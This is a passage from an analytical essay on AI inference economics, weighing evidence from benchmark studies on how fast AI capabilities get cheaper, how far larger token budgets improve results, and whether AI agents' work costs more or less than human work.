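| Cheapest route to a benchmark score (Emberson and Roodman) | 13 times | 1.8 |
| Top of Denain's range (Epoch AI) | 10 times | 2.0 |
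| Bottom of Denain's range (Epoch AI) | 5 times | 2.9 |
| Algorithms alone, GPQA Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.2 times | 4.0 |
| Price per token, whole market (Zhu) | 1.7 times | 9.0 |

The bottom row assumes that the job keeps using the same number of tokens, which is probably too pessimistic. The top row assumes that building a complicated piece of software gets cheaper as fast as answering a multiple-choice question, which nobody has shown. For now, roughly two to four years seems a fair estimate.

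### Training expensive reasoning into a cheaper model

Distillation is one way a capability gets cheaper. A developer has a strong model write out its reasoning on many problems, then trains a smaller model to imitate it. A model's costly reasoning can also be used to improve the same model. The developer generates very long chains of reasoning or many attempts at each problem, discards the attempts that fail a check, and trains the model on this filtered synthetic data, hoping it will learn to solve on its first attempt problems it used to solve only once in many attempts.

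*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference that serves outside users from inference inside a developer's training programme, and says the consequences of the inference boom depend crucially on which dominates. Training on the results of inference turns a running cost into a one-off cost. Suppose a developer spends $10 on each of a million problems, buying 64 attempts at each. The data costs $10 million, or a tenth of a cent per task when spread over ten billion later tasks, and a user who would otherwise have bought 64 attempts may now need only one. RL had a similar effect in the mathematics experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

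The weak point of distillation is the filter that is meant to keep errors out of the training data, because most office work has no automatic check and any error that gets through becomes a training example. The expensive method also has to succeed at least some of the time, or there is nothing to copy. Distillation therefore spreads a capability only after somebody has paid the full price of reaching it.

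The smaller model's size sets another limit. Denain thinks that below some number of parameters, a model probably can't be a strong general agent, however the developer distils it. He adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, studies based on benchmarks exaggerate how quickly useful capability gets cheaper.

Long tasks leave less room to cut tokens than short ones. Greenblatt notes that a model could in principle answer a mathematics problem with a single token if the answer is a number, but a software project takes at least as many tokens as a concise version of its code. An agent also has to run tests and read the results. Denain sees signs that models can do more reasoning in each forward pass, which would shorten their chains of thought, but this may require larger models that cost more per token. Distillation is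 therefore likely to save the most on short questions with checkable answers, which make up most of the benchmarks in the price studies. Greenblatt's argument concerns jobs that take a person hours or days, where the savings are likely to be smaller and there is much less price data.

### Cheaper old capabilities and a more expensive frontier

Even a very fast fall in the cost of existing capabilities would not show that buyers can afford to spend more on new ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10. For example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next record score takes a hundred times as much of it, that record costs ten times as much as the last one.

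Combining the two ranges gives a rough estimate of how much more inference the records required. At the previous year's efficiency, a new record would have cost roughly 15 to 180 times as much as the old one. Falling costs offset a factor of 5 to 10 of that increase, and whoever ran the model paid for the rest.

Greenblatt's explanation, that tasks have grown larger, can't account for that increase. The questions in GPQA Diamond are the same size every year, so a higher cost per question means more spending on the same task, which is also inference scaling by his definition. But the cost started from almost nothing. o3 needed 30 cents per question, which buys about 11 seconds of an expert's time at $100 an hour. The ratio of AI cost to human cost on such questions could rise a long way before anyone preferred to pay a person, but each increase leaves less room for further ones.

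Progress depended more on higher spending on some benchmarks than on others. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the yearly improvement in scores with and without holding the cost of the run constant. With cost held constant, the rate on GPQA Diamond fell by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale. It fell less on AIME, from 2.6 to 2.2, and on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.10 to 0.89. AIME gives the strongest support for the optimistic case, since a model with a 10-cent budget could match the score that a model with a one-dollar budget had reached about three months earlier. These comparisons can't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of larger models. But if they are roughly right, much of the progress in mathematics and coding would have continued without any increase in budgets.

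Denain's argument also gives buyers a reason not to increase their budgets. A buyer who expects the $50,000 job to cost $5,000 next year saves $45,000 by waiting, and should pay now only if getting the result a year earlier is worth more than that. The faster old capabilities get cheaper, the stronger the case for waiting. Large budgets at the frontier therefore depend on buyers with urgent problems, or on developers who want expensive results as training data.

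Recent prices show the same divide. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $3.14 per task on a widely used set of tests. Its successor, Fable 5.1, cost $3.69, even though Anthropic had cut one part of the price by 75%. Mid-tier models offered about 90% of the capability at a sixth of the cost. Token use across the market had grown more than 25-fold in a year, but that total includes new users and more tasks, so it does not show that buyers were spending more on each task.

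## Whether larger budgets keep buying better results

Cheaper tokens let a buyer afford a larger budget, but a larger budget helps only if the model can use it to get better results. On most tests, a model's score rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then levels off at a point that varies widely between tests. On one set of medical questions, scores stop improving before 16,000 tokens, while on some programming and mathematics tasks, newer models' scores are still rising at ten million.

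### Equal gains at multiplying cost

On the straight part of the curve,

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

where *b* is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. A gain of *g* points multiplies the cost by 10^(*g*/*b*), wherever on the line the buyer starts. The inference slope on OpenAI's o1 chart was about 30 points per tenfold increase, so each extra 10 points a little more than doubled the bill. If *b* is only 10, each extra 10 points costs ten times as much, and a gain of 30 points takes the bill from $1 to $1,000.

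No score can exceed 100%, so the line must eventually flatten. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by Ord, describes the full shape as an S-curve whose middle, from about 20% to 80%, looks straight.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the logarithm from a mathematical model in which reasoning is a partly random walk through a network of learned skills. A simpler explanation is that tasks differ hugely in how much work they need. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 289 software and security tasks. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly over such a scale, each tenfold increase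 in budget brings roughly the same number of new tasks within reach, so the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

AISI describes tokens as roughly proportional to human time, with a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. Its round figures suggest a steeper relationship, because tokens increase 1,000-fold, from thousands to millions, while time increases only 60-fold, from minutes to hours. AISI has not yet published the full analysis, so the exponent is best treated as unsettled.

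### Why a rising line may be brute force

A straight line on this kind of chart is weak evidence that a model reasons well. In the Forethought essay, Ord compares o1's chart with the results of *Large Language Monkeys*. That paper ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Its curves also looked straight between about 20% and 80% of problems solved. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than repeated attempts would, mainly because OpenAI had taken so long to develop it, but he couldn't show this from the chart.

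A fairer test would run the old and new models at overlapping budgets and plot their scores alongside those from repeated attempts and from people. If the new model's curve has only shifted to the left, the model reaches the same scores with a fixed fraction of the old budget. A steeper curve, or one that levels off at a higher score, is a more important improvement because the advantage grows with the budget.

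OpenAI's early results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, caused confusion because o1 and o3 were not tested at overlapping levels of compute. Versions of o1 scored between 8% and 32%. A few months later, o3 scored 76% at a low compute setting and 88% at a high one. The low setting for o3 used more than ten times as much compute as the low setting for o1, and the high setting used more than 1,000 times as much, yet many people took the higher scores as a sudden leap in ability. At the high setting, o3 cost about $3,000 to solve a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. OpenAI had also fine-tuned o3 for this benchmark.

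The two o3 results allow a rough estimate of the slope. Using about a hundred times more compute raised the score by 12 points, or 6 points for each tenfold increase, which is a fifth of o1's slope on AIME. A slope that shallow is normal near the top of an S-curve. The dollar figures date from the end of 2024, and the same score would cost far less now, but lower token prices don't change how many times more tokens the last few points require.

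### Many attempts at one problem

A user can spend a larger budget serially, by letting one attempt run longer, or in parallel, by starting many separate attempts. Parallel spending has simple mathematics. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

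1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Attempts | Chance of a success if *p* = 1% | Chance of a success if *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it needs 69 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. If its success rate is 0.01%, it needs about 6,900. At $2 an attempt, the first problem costs $138 and the second nearly $14,000.

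For a problem with a small *p*, the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% as the number of attempts grows about 22-fold. But *p* varies widely across the problems in a benchmark. As attempts increase, the easier problems become almost certain to be solved while the harder ones are only starting to be. The sum of these S-curves can look like a straight line, so brute force can produce the same chart as skilled reasoning.

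The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that *p* describes the problem at hand, rather than an average over many problems. Using the average gives too rosy a forecast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. It solved six in each run, or 13%. If every problem had the same chance of success, two runs together should have solved about 23%. They solved eight problems, or 17%, because four of the six were the same both times. (The runs used different software, which may account for some of the new ones.)

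A larger difficulty is finding the right answer among the wrong ones. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct answer, but picking one at random still has only a 1% chance of success. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help much either, unless the wrong answers are scattered very widely.

The buyer needs a way to check answers, and it has to be more reliable for harder problems. Suppose an automatic test accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. When *p*, the chance that an attempt is correct, is 1%, about half of the answers that pass are correct. When *p* is 0.01%, only about 1% of them are, so more attempts would mostly add wrong answers that pass the test. A test that accepts only 1% of wrong answers is good by the standards of office work, where a manager often has to read the whole document to find a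 mistake.

### What extra attempts bought on unsolved mathematics

Formal proof comes close to a perfect check. In the programming language Lean, a small trusted program verifies every step, so an accepted proof is correct as long as it proves the right statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) reported a test on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them as the most interesting and apparently difficult ones still open in August. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

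A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of Astra's results. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest this may be a modest price for an important open problem.

A pricing error gives a rough idea of what a larger budget would have done. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software used an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. With the extra money, Astra disproved one more conjecture at a cost of $405, raising the count from two to three, though Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the official score.

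They then made many more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different set-ups.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| Number 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Number 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Number 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Number 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Number 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

In total, Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 and got five results. Spending rose elevenfold while the number of results rose two and a half times, so the average cost per result went from $10,000 to $44,000. A planned search would have done better, since some of the money went on settling conjectures 74 and 126 repeatedly. Still, the table shows two conjectures settled every time, three sometimes, and most never, which is the pattern the formula predicts when problems differ greatly.

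The 172 failures don't prove that further attempts would be useless. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 172 attempts would all fail about 18% of the time. At that rate and $300 an attempt, a 50% chance of settling one of these conjectures would cost about $21,000. If the chance per attempt were 0.01%, it would cost $2.1 million. The buyer can't tell which cost applies without first spending much of the money.

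By 29 October 2026, the results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by somebody, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs from OpenAI. So other efforts could solve at least some of the conjectures that Astra failed to solve at these budgets. OpenAI wasn't working to Epoch's limits, so the comparison can't show whether it succeeded because it had a stronger model or because it spent more.

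### Longer work on one problem

The broadest experiment on serial spending is AISI's June 2026 study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. It tested three generations each of Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the model's working memory filled up, the software replaced earlier work with a summary so the model could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it was told after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other half it was told only that the answer had been saved.

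The table below shows the average gain from raising the budget from the top of the usual published range to the study's cap. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
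| TerminalBench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench appears to have little room for further gains in the fourth column, but more in the fifth. Its usual budget was already so large that the study raised it by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, by contrast, using more than 600 times as many tokens barely improved results. On SWE-Bench Pro, most of the benefit had come at smaller budgets. AISI reports a gain of about 25% across the two programming benchmarks as the budget rose from one million to ten million tokens.

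These slopes are uncertain because the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems and gains varied so much between models that the spread is nearly as large as the average. The method also favors large budgets in two ways. First, it counts an attempt as correct if any of its submissions was correct, even where the model couldn't tell which one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to find a correct answer and keep it. Second, the score at a small budget is what an agent had achieved by that point in a long run. An agent that knew it had a small budget might have worked faster, which is also Greenblatt's objection to METR's curves.

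On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, at 16 points versus 13, perhaps because a programming agent can learn a good deal by running the code. Real customers can rarely tell a model whether each draft is right, so the lower figures are the better guide to most paid work.

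The study also divided a fixed budget among several shorter parallel attempts. This worked best on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the model just writes an answer, and worst on benchmarks where an agent builds up its work step by step in a computer environment. An agent halfway through a repair has files, test results and a partial understanding of the program, and a fresh attempt has to produce all of that again.

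### When longer thinking stops helping

Extra thinking can also make an answer worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested two open 32-billion-parameter models on 60 AIME problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model was about to stop early, the software added "Wait" to make it continue. At the limit, the software cut off the reasoning and made the model answer. As the budget grew, the better model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, improved quickly at first and then hardly at all.

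| Thinking budget (tokens) | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

In one problem, the model had the correct count, 220, after 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had changed its answer to 198. Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which a right answer became a wrong one, and in about two thirds of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer.

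The levelling off is much better supported than the decline. The drop of 0.9 points after 12,000 tokens amounts to about half a problem, since each of the 60 problems is worth 1.7 points. The study also reports 79 correct answers lost and 24 gained beyond that budget, which can't be right if accuracy on 60 problems fell by less than one point. The evidence from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, is somewhat stronger: accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000. Zhou and colleagues also found similar declines when models thought for a long time without being forced to, but models tend to think longest about the problems they find hardest, so lower accuracy on those problems is to be expected.

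Their results by difficulty are more useful to a buyer. On a graded set of mathematics problems, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest. A buyer who sets one generous budget for every question wastes most of the money on questions that don't need it.

A limit of 12,000 tokens in a small model is consistent with gains at 10 million tokens in AISI's agents. AISI capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call, the point at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam had peaked in earlier tests. Its larger budgets allowed many calls, with tool results, summaries and new submissions in between. When an agent runs a program and it crashes, the agent gets information that more reasoning would not have provided.

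Forecasting tests whether larger budgets help when nobody can check an answer until the event has happened. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time and had agents predict the answers to 330 questions. The agents could search millions of articles published up to the simulated date and revise their forecasts any number of times. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at all five of its reasoning settings. Accuracy improved up to the "high" setting, where the model made many more tool calls than at the lower ones, but did not improve further at "xhigh", the setting above it.

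Accuracy levelled off far below a perfect score, with the best agent putting the correct outcome first on only about 25% of the questions. When Goel and colleagues stopped the supply of new articles, GPT-5.5's accuracy at the top setting fell from 24.8% to 17.9%. But scarce information was not the only limit, because the same model reached 31.2% when it researched each question separately on the day before the answer was due, without its own earlier forecasts to anchor it. A plateau at one setting may therefore reflect how the agent uses its tokens as much as what the model can do.

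So large budgets help most when the agent keeps getting reliable evidence about its own work. AISI interprets its results similarly, saying the gains look strongest in code, security work and mathematics, where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. But being able to check work isn't enough. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro leveled off after 16 million tokens even though it comes with runnable code, presumably because the remaining tasks were too hard for these models or their attempts kept failing in the same way.

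An earlier Microsoft study, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), also found that gains varied by field and that returns diminished as tasks became more complex. It tested nine models on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, calendar planning and navigation.

Most office work is more like HealthBench or forecasting than a Lean proof. The quality of a strategy memo or a diagnosis becomes clear late, if at all, and spending more on inference for such work may stop improving results at a surprisingly low budget.

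### Whether newer models can use larger budgets

The budget at which results stop improving depends on the model, and there is fair evidence that it is larger for newer models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier on FrontierMath, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6, the newest Anthropic model tested, was still improving at five million tokens. But SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern by generation, and on HealthBench every model levelled off early.

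Newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the study (the original five plus a set of security tasks). On five of the six, they also succeeded more consistently on tasks they were able to solve. They used fewer output tokens to solve tasks on four benchmarks, but not detectably fewer on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

AISI's security tests support the same conclusion. AISI estimated the length of task, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased this from roughly 2 hours to 14. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The stronger model gained far more hours, but the proportional increases were nearly the same, at about sevenfold and sixfold. The better evidence for a real change in the curve is the trend across many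 models, which AISI found to be about 60% steeper at the larger budget. In an earlier round of tests with the security firm Irregular, AISI also found substantial gains for older models.

Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. As an example of a very large budget, AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software. The model made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

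*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) covers a longer period, grouping public benchmark results by the half-year in which each model came out. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, with a test of reasoning over long documents as the main exception. Returns diminished in every period. Over time, scores rose more steeply with added tokens on some benchmarks and less steeply on others, without a steady trend. The analysis compares different models rather than running each at many budgets, so a peak may only mark how many tokens the best model of the period happened to use. Even so, the growth in peak tokens is consistent with AISI's controlled finding that newer models can benefit from larger token budgets.

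It is harder to establish what moves the saturation point. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, and estimates that a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times more inference to reach the same score. The two token counts given for GPQA Diamond imply a factor of 14. More inference can no longer make up for less training once the smaller model's score levels off. OpenAI released its open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger had nine times as much training compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but no more than the smaller one on a test of customer-service tasks.

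How much a larger budget per task improves results depends on training, especially on the hard problems where large budgets matter most. If better models arrive more slowly because reinforcement-learning compute has stopped catching up, the budget at which extra spending stops helping will also rise more slowly.

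## Whether AI work is getting dearer relative to human work

The ratio of AI cost to human cost for the same work determines how far inference budgets can grow before hiring a person becomes cheaper. Two analyses have tried to track this ratio across successive models using METR's tests of AI agents on software tasks, and they disagree. Toby Ord found moderate evidence that AI work is becoming more expensive per hour of equivalent human work. A 2026 analysis from Redwood Research put the ratio at about 3% for recent frontier models and found no upward trend.

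### Ord's lines of constant hourly cost

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) defines an agent's hourly cost as the price of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If that task takes a person two hours and the agent does it for $20, the agent costs $10 an hour, however quickly it finishes.

Ord first asked METR what it had spent on testing each model. METR told him this would be a poor guide, because it runs every model until the results stop improving and sometimes goes far past that point. He turned instead to a chart from METR's report on GPT-5, which plots each model's time horizon against the money allowed per task. Both axes are logarithmic. If work costs *c* dollars an hour, a budget *B* buys a horizon *H* = *B*/*c*, so

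log *H* = log *B* − log *c*

Each hourly rate is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper rates lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the line that just touches its curve at the sweet spot, where the model's hourly rate is lowest. He placed the saturation point where the curve's slope has fallen to a tenth, so that spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

| Model and point on its curve | Cost per hour of human work | Share of a $120 wage |
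|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, cheapest point | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, start of its plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3, cheapest point | $40 | 33% |
| o3, 1.5-hour tasks (its full horizon) | $350 | 292% |

The $120 is METR's figure for a human software engineer. On these numbers, GPT-5 needs about $10 for a 45-minute horizon and $240 for a two-hour one, which is 25 times the money for less than three times the length. An attempt by o3 at its full horizon costs $525 and fails half the time.

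Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord concluded that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable growth in inference spending, and that practical use of agents will fall further and further behind the trend.

Ord acknowledged that the OpenAI models looked oddly expensive next to those from Anthropic and xAI. METR seemed to have estimated their prices from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive model, and he suspected that their true costs were several times lower. This pricing problem is serious because his upward trend in dollars depends largely on o3 and GPT-5. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest, although longer horizons still go with more tokens. Ord also had only a few models and did not plot their costs against release dates.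 When a reader pointed out that the data were narrow, he agreed that they were enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

### What successful runs cost

The Redwood analysis estimates the cost of each run from the tokens used and divides it by the human cost of the same task. For each model, it then selects the tasks that the model completed and that were 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon, or roughly 95 to 155 minutes for a model with a two-hour horizon. The model's cost ratio is the median ratio among these successes.

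Current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as humans for the same work, or $3.60 for work that would take a human an hour at a wage of $120 per hour. This ratio showed no upward trend as the models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours, and using a wider or narrower range of task lengths gave the same result.

In a second test, Redwood estimated how much progress would slow if buyers refused to pay more than a set fraction of human cost. It estimated the chance that a model passes a task of a given length, then multiplied it by the chance that a passing run stays under the cap. The affordable horizon is the longest task length for which the product is at least 50%. For example, if a model passes 70% of four-hour tasks and 80% of those passes are under the cap, the product is 56%, so four hours counts as affordable.

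Since 2024, this affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no cap and with caps as low as 1/32 of human cost. At a human wage of $120 an hour, the lowest cap allows $3.75 for each hour the work would take a human. Some models drop out under low caps, so those trends rest on fewer points, but enough recent models cleared even the lowest cap to estimate a trend.

This is stronger evidence than the 3% figure because expensive successes stay in the sample and count as failures. It also limits the cost of failed attempts. A buyer who stops every attempt at 1/32 of human cost and succeeds half the time pays at most 1/16 of human cost per success. To set that cutoff, the buyer would need to know beforehand roughly how long a person would take.

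### Why the same tests give opposite answers

The methods disagree mostly because they calculate different ratios. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length to the results from all its tasks, and a model's horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In the budget charts, any run still unfinished when the money runs out counts as a failure.

When the budget goes up, the extra money mainly buys successes on long tasks, because the model had already finished most of the short tasks it could do. Those successes shift the whole fitted curve to the right and lengthen the horizon, even though tasks near the horizon cost no more than before. Redwood traced this effect for GPT-5. With budgets under $1, most of the growth in its horizon came from tasks of up to 16 minutes. Above $10, most of the growth came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which moved the horizon from about two hours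 towards three and a half.

GPT-5 therefore needs a budget of at least $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours. But when it succeeds on a task of that length, the median cost is $1.29. The two methods compare as follows for a 90-minute task, which would cost $180 in wages.

| Method | Amount divided | Cost per hour | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | $10 budget | $6.67 | 5.6% |
| Redwood | $1.29 actual cost | $0.86 | 0.7% |

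Ord divides a budget large enough for very long jobs by the length of a much shorter one. Redwood repeated his calculation with its own price estimates and got $5 to $59 an hour, depending on the model. These figures were 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. If the overstatement were the same for every model, Ord's trend would be unaffected, but an overstatement that varies this much could create or hide a trend.

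Even the highest recalculated figure, $59, is only about half of a $120 wage. So Ord's most striking result, that some models cost as much as a person, probably depends a good deal on the o1 prices as well as on his method.

In a July review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) notes that giving every task the same budget measures something different from setting an average budget and varying the spending with each task's difficulty. Customers pay for the tokens they use, so Redwood's figure is closer to a real bill, but it leaves out failed attempts, which buyers also pay for. METR also describes a measure that includes failures, the average cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success.

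If GPT-5's successes cost $1.29 on average and half of all attempts fail, each success costs $2.58 in total when failures stop as early as successes do, and $11.29 when every failure runs to the $10 limit. These totals are 1.4% to 6.3% of the human cost of the 90-minute task. Ord's $10 is therefore a reasonable guess for the pessimistic case, which is still far below human wages.

### How far to trust the 3%

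A model fails about half the tasks near its horizon, and those it solves are probably the ones that needed the fewest tokens. Redwood accepts this and puts more weight on the trend than on the level. The same effect probably explains an odd result in its data, where the cost ratio falls as successful tasks get longer. Agents solve few of the long tasks, and the ones they solve are most likely the cheap ones.

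The trend is less vulnerable to this problem, because Redwood measures every model where it fails about half the time, so the selection should be about as severe for each. Ratios also stayed well below 1, with no upward trend, at the horizon where models succeed 80% of the time, although o1 and o1-preview were notably more expensive there. Including failed runs raised the medians for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but barely changed most of the others.

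The prices are rougher because METR's data include only a total token count for most runs. Redwood multiplied that count by the simple average of input and output prices on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. Suppose a model charges $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The simple average is $18, but if only a tenth of the tokens are output, the true average is $8.40. Redwood compared its estimates with a few runs whose exact cost METR had recorded and found them reasonable.

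An error in an early model's price could also distort the trend. For example, OpenRouter's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was twice what Anthropic charged directly, which makes the model look more expensive than it was. A twofold error is small compared with the hundredfold range in Ord's hourly costs, but it could hide a slow rise in costs after that model.

Both analyses also depend on METR's choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a missing option in OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens per action. METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, and warned that comparing token use between models can mislead. METR also aims for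 the best score a model can reach, so a user trying to save money might pay less.

METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires lack an employee's background. If an employee would take a third of the time, a 3% ratio of AI cost to human cost becomes 9%. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and agents do worse on messy tasks.

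A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In Ord's calculation, the first step cuts the hourly cost tenfold if the budget stays the same, so a model can look far cheaper after a small gain in ability. This may explain some of the steep early slopes in his curves. Redwood's three-month doubling time could also be too fast a guide to future progress, to the extent that earlier models were still improving within this easier range. The comparison between capped and uncapped progress is less affected because both cross the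 same range.

### Newer evidence on cost

Ord commented on a draft of the Redwood analysis but does not seem to have published a reply. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if METR's horizons kept rising partly through higher inference spending. Redwood's data do not rule that out for future models, but they make higher spending an unlikely explanation for most of the rise so far.

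METR has since published cost data on newer models, though for a different kind of work. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. METR (2026) used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model to calculate that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% reduction in training time. It then gave agents built on six models up to $10,000 each for tokens and chips. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same gain, and above which a person is better value.

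GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress on this task, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300 (Claude Opus 4.8), and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. Newer models have therefore become better value relative to people on this task.

But the agents' advantage runs out quickly. Opus 4.8 had cut training time by about 1.3% after spending $3,300, and by about 1.5% at the end of its run. The last $6,700 or so therefore bought roughly another 0.2%, which a person would have delivered for about $500. The contest's maintainer would also have accepted only about 60% of the total speed-up, because some of the changes were too brittle.

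These figures include more than inference costs. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of most bills, and METR thinks its set-up wasted a lot of that. The figures also depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% gain costs $1,000 in human work instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon falls to $120. At $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The Decoder points out that the study leaves out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

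The speedrun result is compatible with a cost ratio of 3%. Most of METR's standard tasks have a pass mark, and the 3% figure is for runs that reached it. The speedrun has no pass mark, so an agent can keep spending after it has run out of good ideas. A single model can therefore be far cheaper than a person on work it can finish, but far more expensive on the next small improvement.

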